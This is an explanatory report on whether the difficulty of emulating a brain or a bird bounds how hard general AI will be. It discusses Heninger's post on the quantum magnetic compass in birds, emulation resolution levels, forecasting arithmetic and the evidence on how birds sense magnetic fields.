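# Does the difficulty of emulating a brain or a bird tell us how hard general AI will be?

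## What is being asked, and who raised it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into software by scanning it in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model. AI forecasters care about the idea because they want to know how hard it is to build a machine with all the abilities of an animal or a person, and they have no agreed way of measuring how far away that is. A good enough copy of a brain would have those abilities, and biology offers at least some evidence about how detailed the copy would have to be. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) compared the two goals in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose vocabulary researchers still use. They wrote that emulation seems to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI research has no clear measure of how far off success is. The difficulty of copying a brain therefore looks like a guide to the difficulty of general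 AI, though people disagree about how good a guide it is.

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) raised the question about birds instead of brains in *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics*, posted on 14 February 2023 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He argued that birds are harder to copy than many people assume and that this matters for AI. MATS, the AI safety research programme where he now works, lists his background as plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory.

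The post is short and partly a joke. Its title is a play on WBE, the usual abbreviation for whole brain emulation, and its last line allows an exception in case birds aren't real. Heninger labelled it "Written for engagement" and promised a more sober analysis soon. At the top he quoted two colleagues. Zach Stein-Perlman called bird navigation "surprisingly cruxy for the future of AI", where a crux is a point that a disagreement depends on. Richard Korzekwa commented, "This seems pretty wrong."

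All of this is fair warning against holding Heninger to every phrase. Still, there is a definite argument underneath, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A complete emulation of a bird would do everything a bird does. The difficulty of making one is therefore an upper bound on the difficulty of making AI that does everything a bird does: the AI might be easier to build, but it cannot be harder.
2. To estimate that bound, one has to know how much detail the emulation needs. Cells might be enough, or proteins, or it might take something finer still.
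3. Birds navigate extremely well. Homing pigeons have returned from 1,800 km away, and white-crowned sparrows have reached their wintering grounds after researchers moved them 3,700 km. One of the cues birds use is the earth's magnetic field, and the leading account of how they sense it involves the spins of two electrons in the retina (spin is the quantum property that makes an electron behave like a tiny magnet).
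4. A model of the bird's navigation therefore needs a quantum mechanical description of those spins, which is a far finer level of detail than cells or proteins.
5. So at least parts of the emulation need much higher resolution, and the whole is harder than one would otherwise expect.
6. Anyone whose picture of AI would have predicted a much simpler emulation should update.

Heninger expects that a modeller could describe most of the bird much more coarsely than at the quantum level. He also grants that the quantum system in question is simple, and that its only output of interest is the amount of two chemical products at a given magnetic field. Once the modeller has calculated those amounts, they can probably simulate the rest of the bird without quantum mechanics.

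Despite these concessions, he gives some reasons to suspect that the problem extends beyond the compass. Birds are so complicated that it is a little surprising when anyone understands any part of them in detail. If one part needs quantum mechanics, other parts are more likely to need it too. And if another part depended on quantum effects in a more complicated way, biologists would almost certainly not have found out yet, because good evidence for a complex model of a living thing is much harder to get than for a simple one. On its index page, AI Impacts (2023) reduced the post to the claim that emulating a bird requires much higher resolution than the reader might expect.

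In *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?*, lukeprog (2011) had raised this worry on the forum LessWrong almost twelve years earlier. Heninger added the example of a specific organ in a specific animal, and an explicit instruction to forecasters.

### Emulation, simulation and resolution

Much of the argument depends on what counts as an emulation. The word comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains and distinguished emulation, which mimics the internal causes of a system's outward results, from simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

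They also gave a stricter version. Let the original system have a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it stays close to the original and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. An emulation is a simulation in which F is also the same rule as the original's f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A printed tide table matches the height of the sea quite well without modelling the moon or the water, so it simulates the tide in the loose sense but doesn't emulate it.

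Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. No model could match a particular brain moment by moment for long, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory, or report that there was none. In remarks that the Allen Institute,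 a research nonprofit in Seattle, published in May 2026, Max Schons, who led the project, said that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they replicate certain aspects of human behaviour. He added that they do not process information with the architecture of a human brain.

The same distinction between simulation and emulation applies to birds. A program that guides a virtual pigeon home using satellite positions simulates homing, but an emulation would have to navigate the way a real pigeon does and get lost in the same conditions.

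Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. Heninger's whole bird emulation also has to cover the senses, since the compass he describes is in the eye. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a generic member of a species, with the full range of typical behaviour and learning, from emulating one particular brain with its memories and skills. Heninger's argument needs only a generic bird, because it is about what birds in general can do.

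Resolution is the finest level of detail that an emulation has to represent. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007:

| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in early AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas and the links between them |
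| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within cells |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
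| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Further down the table, a modeller needs less insight into what the brain is doing but far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the computing demands might become fundamentally infeasible at level 11. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put the level needed for a human brain somewhere from 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about the coarser models, and two suggested that some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Electron spins belong at level 11, which is much finer than anyone in that poll suggested and gives some idea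 of what Heninger means by higher resolution than expected.

Stopping anywhere above the bottom row assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the behaviour of the larger parts no longer depends on the details of the smaller ones. Lasers have this property, because physicists can predict a laser's output without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked it too. They also allow that an emulation might use different levels for different parts of the system, as Heninger does when he uses quantum mechanics only for the compass.

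Nobody has settled which level is right. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

### General AI and transformative AI

General AI is AI that can do everything some reference animal can do. When nobody names the animal, the reference is a human, and the usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People differ on how literally to take "everything". In a later overview of his opinions, AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger requires the AI to do anything a human can do, and do it better. He calls this the Annie Oakley definition, after the song "Anything You Can Do". In his view, an AI that beat people at every well-specified task would not meet it, because people also do, and invent, things that nobody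 has specified as tasks.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the concept for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left a lot to judgment, he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of several ways. It could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at a cost similar to employing people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky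 says that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects to the short definition because it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would be. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand what the organisation meant.

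Heninger's overview instead uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could pose an existential threat. The dangers he considers most important include AI that hacks nuclear arsenals or engineers viruses. Software that took over half of all paid work would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense even if it could never threaten anyone's survival. Heninger's sense might cover a system that could do little except design plagues, even if it left the economy mostly unchanged. This report uses Karnofsky's sense unless it says it is using Heninger's.

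With these terms in place, there are three claims that are easy to run together:

- Emulating an animal is hard.
- Building AI with all of an animal's abilities is hard, whatever method the builders use.
- Building transformative AI is hard.

Emulating a bird, building an AI with a bird's abilities, and building transformative AI are different projects. A team could fail to emulate a pigeon and still build a machine that flies, finds its way home, and does whatever else pigeons do. Another team could build an AI that reshapes the world economy but has no sense of direction. Heninger's evidence about the magnetic compass shows that emulation is hard, and he connects this to AI with a bird's abilities by treating the difficulty of emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of building such an AI. He does not mention transformative AI in the bird post, though in the overview he ranks it as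 the most achievable of the three goals.

### What it means to update

To update is to change a probability in response to evidence. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when one works with odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance, or odds of 30 to 70, to the claim that emulating a bird requires finer detail than proteins. She then reads about the magnetic compass and judges such a finding three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her new odds are 90 to 70, or a probability of about 56%.

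That is an update about emulation, which is separate from a forecast about AI. In his post, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years of 2016. Evidence about birds should change such a forecast only to the extent that it was based on how hard emulation is. Heninger directs his call to update at people whose understanding of AI would have led them to expect a much simpler bird, so someone who already expected quantum effects has nothing to revise. He does not say how large the revision should be for everyone else.

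## Does the difficulty of emulation limit the difficulty of general AI?

Some years before Heninger asked what bird emulation implies about the difficulty of AI, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used brain emulation to argue that AI is coming at all. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
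3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A machine is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and "before long" means within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest in building AI, or a deliberate effort to prevent it might hinder its development.

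The second premise matters most for the bird argument. Chalmers supports it by saying that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. His argument already covers the bottom row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table of levels. If a bird's compass depends on electron spins, the simulation can include them. Chalmers would then have somewhat less confidence about the date, since a finer model needs a bigger computer.

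Philosophers have mostly attacked the other two premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more than machines. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulated brain might still have no mind. Chalmers avoids Searle and Block's objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. This seems right for forecasting, because a system that acts like a brilliant engineer will change the world in the same ways whether or not it has an inner life. He also argues that if brains exploit some process beyond ordinary computation, engineers could build a device that exploits it too, since an AI need not be an ordinary computer.

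Chalmers was asking whether AI will arrive. Heninger's claim about difficulty needs a slightly different argument:

1. A complete emulation of an animal does everything the animal does.
2. An artificial system that does everything the animal does is general AI, with that animal as the reference.
3. So a complete emulation is one way to build general AI.
4. A goal is only as hard as the easiest way of reaching it.
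5. So general AI is no harder than a complete emulation.

The argument's logic is hard to fault. The first two premises follow almost directly from the meanings of the words, and the fourth matches how people ordinarily talk about difficulty (a mountain is as hard to climb as its easiest path). The doubts are about how much the conclusion helps a forecaster.

### Copying without understanding

Emulation interests forecasters because it might let people build an intelligent system without first understanding intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that designing such a system from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people face. Computers might then match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change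 state as they interact. With those models and a detailed enough scan, they could emulate the whole brain.

Hanson compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in. He used the same comparison in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, John Horgan's interview with him about his later book on emulation.

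Sandberg and Bostrom likewise think an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but not an account of why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. Their example is coherent oscillations, the synchronised rhythms that may help a brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of those properties will produce them, even if the modellers never notice. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

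This is why emulation has a better-defined goal than AI research. Researchers can at least try to list what a brain scan must record and estimate how much computing the model would need.

A modeller doesn't need to understand the brain's overall organisation, but does need to know all the local rules that matter. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that deciding which data are relevant takes some understanding, and they assume that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately. A team that had never heard of the magnetic compass in Heninger's example would probably leave electron spins out of its model. In Hanson's terms, it would be porting a program in a language it only partly knew. The resulting bird might fly and sing normally but get lost on cloudy nights.

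### An upper bound works in one direction

Suppose that emulation would succeed in 2070 and the best other method in 2050. General AI then arrives in 2050. If emulation turns out to be much harder and slips to 2120, AI still arrives in 2050. Now suppose instead that the other method would succeed only in 2090. The same bad news about emulation delays AI from 2070 to 2090, but no further, however hard emulation gets. These dates are invented, but the rule behind them is general. AI arrives at the earlier of two dates:

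date of general AI = min(date by emulation, date by another route)

Evidence that emulation is easy therefore shows that general AI is easy, but evidence that emulation is hard only removes one route to general AI or makes that route longer. Heninger's evidence about the bird's compass raises the upper bound on the difficulty of general AI, but doesn't show that general AI is any harder.

How much the difficulty of emulation matters to a forecast of general AI depends on the other routes to it. Chalmers lists direct programming, machine learning, and artificial evolution. He doubts that direct programming will succeed but does not rule out the others.

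Let E be the chance that emulation produces general AI by some date t, and let O be the chance that any other route does. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − E)(1 − O), so

P(AI by t) = 1 − (1 − E)(1 − O)

Take E = 0.2, and compare a forecaster who is optimistic about other routes with one who is not:

| Chance by other routes (O) | Forecast when E = 0.2 | Forecast if E falls to 0.1 | Forecast with emulation ruled out |
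|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 30% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either chance. But they show why two sensible people could react very differently to the bird post. Ruling out emulation lowers the optimist's estimate by 2 percentage points and the pessimist's by 14. In general, the drop is E × (1 − O), which can never exceed the chance the forecaster gave to emulation. The compass doesn't rule out emulation, so the third column is probably closer than the fourth to what a reader of the post should believe.

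The larger loss is the relevant one for some forecasters. According to Chalmers, some predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, rest on estimates of when people will be able to emulate an entire human brain. Anyone who believed in early AI mainly for that reason, and who assumed that a coarse model would be enough, should take seriously any evidence that emulation needs finer detail. Chalmers's sense was that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic. He still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and he did not tie this to any single route.

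The bound may also be very loose, because an emulation has to reproduce an animal's weaknesses as well as its abilities. In a LessWrong discussion of Heninger (2023), one reader asked why a designer couldn't give the AI a compass. Someone replied that weak magnetic fields oscillating at the right frequency disorient real birds, and that a bird with an ordinary compass added would probably not get lost in the same way. A modeller could add a rule for this case, but such rules cover only the effects that people already know about.

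The reply defends the claim that emulation needs the physics well, but it also shows how different emulation and AI can be. Somebody building a machine that finds its way home has no reason to copy a bird's failure near a radio transmitter. If "everything a bird does" includes the bird's mistakes, general AI is close to emulation by definition, and the difficulty of copying birds is then much weaker evidence of how hard it will be to build the AI that most people are working on.

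### What if the emulation is too slow or too expensive?

A perfect emulation of a pigeon that ran a thousand times slower than the pigeon would take about fourteen months to complete a ten-hour flight home. It would still count as a success by the definitions above. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to differ from the original in speed, and Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so in his view slowing a system down does not by itself make it less intelligent. Yet the emulated pigeon would be too slow to steer a real aircraft through wind, and an emulated engineer running at the same speed would need a thousand years to do a year's work.

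A slow emulation might still be useful for research. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because nobody will yet have the experience to know which details are necessary. Researchers could remove details from a slow emulation one at a time and see whether its behaviour stayed the same. That might well lead to a faster emulation, or to an AI that borrowed only the useful parts.

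Cost could be a more serious obstacle than speed. As Sandberg and Bostrom note, showing that a computer could in principle compute what a brain does fails to show that the computation is feasible. Heninger explained the worst case in a comment on the AI Impacts blog. An exact description of a quantum system gains three dimensions with every particle, so the cost of computing it grows roughly as

cost ∝ (system size)^(3N)

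for N particles. Say that the calculation uses 100 grid points in each direction. One particle then needs a million values, two need a trillion, and ten need 10^60. Heninger wrote that the best solvers he knew of handle up to six dimensions, which is two particles. Physicists get around this with drastic approximations, and in his view it is really not clear when those can be trusted.

He describes the bird's compass as simpler than a two-particle problem, so it is still tractable. He also thinks the brain is far simpler than an arbitrary quantum system with the same number of atoms, but he worries that some other part of an animal might not be so simple. If emulating a brain required treating even ten particles exactly, because nobody could approximate them, emulation would be hopeless in practice, though still possible in principle. The difficulty of emulation would still be an upper bound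 on the difficulty of general AI, but it would be too high to be useful for forecasting.

For this reason, E should be the chance of an emulation that is fast and cheap enough for the forecaster's question. Someone who only wants to know whether machines can think may count even an extremely slow emulation. Such an emulation is irrelevant to Karnofsky's question of whether AI could do most jobs at about the cost of employing people.

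### Are the two routes independent?

The formula assumes that emulation and the other routes succeed or fail independently, which is almost certainly false. Both need large amounts of computing power, and a war or a ban on AI research could stop both. Brain research also contributes to AI. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation to help engineers build systems modelled on the nervous system, with uses in pattern recognition and AI.

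Chalmers expected a finished emulation to help as well. He pointed out that emulation is not clearly "extendible", meaning that beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But he thought that running a copy on faster hardware, modifying it or studying it could greatly speed up the search for an extendible method.

One can allow for this by replacing O with q, the chance that another route succeeds if emulation fails:

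P(AI by t) = 1 − (1 − E)(1 − q)

The pessimist, with E = 0.2 and O = 0.3, might instead give other routes a 70% chance if emulation succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails. The overall chance for other routes is still 30%, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. But the combined forecast is now only 36%, and it should drop to 20% if the forecaster learns that emulation will fail. That drop is 16 points instead of 14, and it ends 10 points below the 30% that the simple formula gave.

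The optimist's forecast changes much less. Even if other routes were certain to succeed whenever emulation did, an overall O of 0.9 would mean a q of 0.875, so ruling out emulation would lower the forecast only from 90% to 87.5%. Dependence between the routes therefore affects the result somewhat, but the forecaster's prior confidence in other routes affects it much more.

It also matters why emulation fails. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the main obstacle to a quantum-level model may be that scanning cannot, even in principle, record all the quantum detail of a brain. Such a limit would be very weak evidence about whether machine learning can produce general AI. If emulation failed because intelligence depends on intricate features of the brain, O might have to fall too, though whether an animal's complexity is evidence of such dependence is a separate dispute.

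Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, makes a practical case for keeping the emulation route open in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024). He starts from an argument in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner estimated that the effective computing power behind leading AI systems would grow more than ten-billionfold over the decade. Much of this growth would come from one-time gains, such as moving from million-dollar models to computing clusters that cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Spending could not rise much beyond that, so AGI would probably come soon or might take a long time.

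Koene thinks the second possibility deserves as much attention as the first. If clusters of that size fail to produce AGI, further scaling is unlikely to be worth the money compared with, for example, hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas about systems and algorithms, which may well have to come from studying the brain. He recommends work on whole brain emulation to anyone who wants a hedge for the next decade.

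The two-route formula shows why this is sensible even for someone who expects scaling to work. If O falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the contribution of the same 20% chance of emulation rises from 2 points to 14. (These are the illustrative numbers again, and Koene gives none of his own.)

But his hedge also partly supports the other routes. He mostly hopes emulation research will show how the different algorithms in different parts of the brain work together. He also wants models built from detailed scans of particular brains, so that researchers can trace causes through actual circuits instead of relying on correlations. An AI developer could use these insights without ever completing an emulation. The hedge is also imperfect because a slowdown in hardware progress would hold back emulation along with all other work that needs a large computer.

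### Evolution as a second bound

Chalmers offers another argument from biology, based on evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. If this is right, it gives a second upper bound on the difficulty of general AI, which does not depend on how much detail an emulated brain needs.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, the fact that a blind process found a design for intelligence is evidence that such a design is not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some means. In the second, engineers would rerun evolution's search, using programs that generate many candidate designs and keep the best.

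Rerunning evolution appears to require an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's insects at about 10^24, a deliberately high figure, and raised it to 10^25 to allow for other animals. The most detailed neuron models they considered need up to about 10^10 operations per second for each neuron. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the requirement by another 10^9, bringing it to 10^44 operations per second. With much cruder neuron models, their estimate fell as low as 10^31. The most powerful supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16, and they judged that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

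Engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, since much of natural selection acted on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought the efficiency gain might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody had a good basis for choosing among these. Rerunning evolution therefore gives only a very loose upper bound.

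A deeper problem with both versions is that human beings were bound to find that evolution had succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every such planet. This is an observation selection effect. Only beings for whom the process worked are there to observe the result, so their observation can't by itself show that the process was easy.

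Whether human evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't favour either the hypothesis that this is easy or the hypothesis that it is hard. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. This multiplies the odds on easy evolution by about 10^1000, which outweighs any plausible evidence on the other side. It also makes people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they gave the idea any nonzero chance to begin with. Reaching such strong conclusions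 from so little evidence is a reason to be wary of the assumption.

Those who prefer the self-sampling assumption have to look at the details of the fossil record, including the timing of human evolution. If intelligence required several steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would tend to be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth probably had only about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, out of more than five billion in total. In a model of Hanson's with seven such steps, only 21% of planets that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely, but the model allows for a few, any of which could have been enormously improbable.

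Animals outside the human line provide other evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. So did crows and ravens, whose line split from that of humans about 300 million years ago. Human existence did not depend on these animals becoming clever, so their abilities suggest that memory and tool use are not very hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. Shulman and Bostrom add that nervous systems may have been a fluke, and that whatever makes a crow clever may not scale up to human intelligence.

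The choice of a bird matters for the evolutionary argument, which is stronger for AI with a crow's abilities than for AI with a human's. Human observers could have found themselves on a planet without clever birds, but not on one without humans. Arguing from emulation avoids this selection effect for both species. Even if human intelligence was a one-in-10^1000 accident, human brains now exist to copy, and the improbability of their evolution doesn't make them harder to scan.

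## Does emulating a bird require quantum mechanics?

Heninger picked the magnetic compass because a description in terms of cells or proteins seems to leave out the part that senses the field. Whether he is right depends on how the compass works, which biologists still dispute, and on what "require" means. A modeller who needs quantum mechanics once, to find out how a molecule responds to a magnetic field, has a much easier job than one whose emulation must repeat the quantum calculation every time it runs.

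### How the proposed compass works

The earth's magnetic field measures between 25 and 65 microteslas, about a hundredth the strength of a small fridge magnet. Hore (2026), an Oxford chemist and a leading proponent of the idea that birds detect this field with a chemical reaction, grants in *Radiofrequency disorientation in migratory birds* that it sounds "ludicrous", because the field's effect on a molecule involves millions of times less energy than a chemical bond. But some reactions pass through a brief stage from which they can go either of two ways. The field only has to change how often they go each way, which doesn't require breaking any bonds.

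*The Quantum Compass Mechanism in Cryptochromes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2025) traces the hypothesis to 1978, when Klaus Schulten and colleagues proposed that a reaction of this kind occurs in the bird's retina. In 2000, Thorsten Ritz and collaborators suggested that it happens in cryptochromes, a family of light-sensitive proteins.

The process would begin when blue light strikes a cryptochrome. Hore thinks the most likely one is CRY4a, probably in photoreceptors called double cones. The protein holds a smaller molecule, FAD, which absorbs the light. An electron then hops to the FAD along a chain of four tryptophans, which are building blocks of the protein. The electron was originally paired with another, so the transfer leaves one unpaired electron on the FAD and another on the tryptophan at the far end of the chain. The FAD and that tryptophan form the radical pair.

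At first the spins of the two electrons point in opposite directions, an arrangement called a singlet. When the spins are parallel, the arrangement is called a triplet. Many of the nearby hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei are tiny magnets, and they drive the pair back and forth between singlet and triplet at a mixture of frequencies up to about 100 million cycles per second. The earth's magnetic field slightly alters this oscillation. The size of the change depends on the angle between the field and the molecule, because the magnetic effect of the nuclei on the electrons is stronger in some directions than in others.

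Meanwhile, two reactions compete. The electron can go back, which returns the protein to its resting state, or the FAD can gain a proton while the tryptophan loses one, which produces a signalling state. A pair can return to rest only as a singlet, so the time it spends as a triplet affects how much of the signalling state builds up. The radical pair lasts for microseconds, but the signalling state might persist for minutes. When the bird turns its head, the angle changes, and so does the amount of the signalling state. Neurons pass the difference to a part of the brain that processes vision. Nobody yet knows how the cell converts the chemical change into a nerve signal.

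### The evidence from birds and test tubes

The hypothesis fits what biologists know about songbird behavior. Songbirds' compass depends on light, and it responds to the tilt of the magnetic field lines but not to which end is north. Researchers have also purified CRY4a from the European robin, a night migrant, and found that it forms a fairly long-lived radical pair whose reactions respond to magnetic fields.

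The test-tube result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a protein can evidently respond to a magnet without being part of a compass. Hore reports related properties in cryptochromes from chickens, fruit flies and a plant, and thinks magnetic sensitivity may be common to all cryptochromes that bind FAD. Chickens do not migrate, and behavioural studies have cast doubt on whether fruit flies sense magnetic fields.

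Experiments with radio waves come closer to testing the mechanism in a living bird. In 2004 experimenters put robins in Emlen funnels, cages that record which way a restless migrant tries to go. The robins became disoriented when exposed to a field oscillating at 7 megahertz or a band of noise between 0.1 and 10 megahertz, though both were at least a hundred times weaker than the earth's field. Groups in Frankfurt, Oldenburg and St Petersburg have reported such effects in four species of songbird, with fields as weak as 1 nanotesla, about 50,000 times weaker than the earth's. On the Oldenburg campus, robins in wooden huts could not use their magnetic compass amid the ordinary electrical noise of the buildings. They could use it when researchers lined the huts with grounded aluminium, but not after the researchers disconnected the grounding.

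The most impressive evidence comes from the frequencies that disorient birds. An oscillating field can disturb a radical pair only if its frequency matches a gap between two of the pair's energy levels. Physicists calculated from the known magnetic properties of FAD and tryptophan that the largest gap corresponds to about 116 megahertz, so higher frequencies should have no effect. Eurasian blackcaps lost their orientation in bands centred on 5 and 80 megahertz but kept it at 140 and 240. Their behaviour was ambiguous between 110 and 120 megahertz. An unrelated process in the bird would be very unlikely to have the same cut-off.

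The strength of the fields, however, makes no sense on the same theory. Hore gives a rule of thumb for when a field has an appreciable effect on a radical pair:

B × τ ≥ 20

Here B is the field's strength in microteslas, and τ is how long the spins keep up their coordinated motion, in microseconds. If τ is about 1, the field must be at least 20 microteslas, and the earth's field is strong enough. A radio field of 0.1 microteslas, at the top of the range that disorients birds, would need a τ of 200. Nobody has seen coordinated motion last nearly that long in such molecules at body temperature. In Hore's simplified calculation, this radio field changes the compass signal about 5,000 times less than the earth's field does, and a radio field of 1 nanotesla changes it about 50 million times less. He says that he and other researchers have responded by "suspending disbelief" and continuing with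 the experiments.

*Influence of Oscillating Magnetic Fields on the Electric Dipole Moment* (2026) cites a 2020 report by Bojarinova and colleagues that oscillating fields applied to the eyes of garden warblers did not affect the birds' magnetic compass. This is hard to explain if radio waves disrupt the compass by jamming a sensor in the retina.

### Ears, livers and the energy limit

Radio waves might instead disturb a different organ. A changing magnetic field creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, an effect called induction. Biologists have suggested that sharks sense magnetic fields this way, with the surrounding sea water completing the circuit. *Myths in magnetosensation* (Nimpf and Keays, 2022) explains that most researchers dismissed the idea for birds because air does not conduct. But the fluid in the semicircular canals of the inner ear could form a circuit inside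 the bird's head.

In November 2025, David Keays's laboratory in Munich published evidence for this from pigeons. According to LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear* (2025), the researchers exposed pigeons to magnetic fields, mapped activity across the brain, and found a strong response in a region connected to the inner ear. They also found cells in the ear with highly sensitive electrical channels like those sharks use to detect prey. *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (Nordmann, Balay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain response did not depend on light. Keays calls the sensor a "dark compass" and thinks a light-dependent compass probably exists as well.

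According to the review *Magnetoreception in birds*, experiments that search for magnetic pathways in the brain normally use fields that change much faster than anything in nature. This matters especially for induction, because a faster change induces a higher voltage. A response seen in the laboratory might therefore not occur in flight.

The same dependence on speed could explain why birds are so sensitive to radio waves. A 1-nanotesla field oscillating a million times a second changes about 20 times faster, in teslas per second, than a 50-microtesla field does for a bird turning its head once a second. Hore accepts that induction might account for the strength of the effect, but he is much less convinced that it explains the 116-megahertz cut-off. He also points out that a separate sensor for radio waves would not count against a radical-pair compass, because birds could have both.

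A third candidate appeared in May 2026. AP's *Pigeons may be navigating with their liver, study suggests* (2026) describes experiments on immune cells that store iron in the pigeon's liver. *To travel far on cloudy days, pigeons listen to their gut* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researchers trained 34 pigeons on a 12-mile route in southern Germany. Pigeons without these cells got lost on overcast days but could steer by the sun on clear ones. Outside experts told AP that the claim needs more work. Patel refers to the cells' "quantum properties", but these have nothing to do with radical pairs. The iron is superparamagnetic, meaning its particles are so small that they act as magnets only in a magnetic field.

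These sensors differ enormously in how close they come to the limits that quantum physics sets. Kominis and Gkoudinakis (2024), in *Approaching the quantum limit of energy resolution in animal magnetoreception*, compare them using a bound that many laboratory instruments obey:

(δB)² × V × τ ÷ 2μ₀ ≥ ħ

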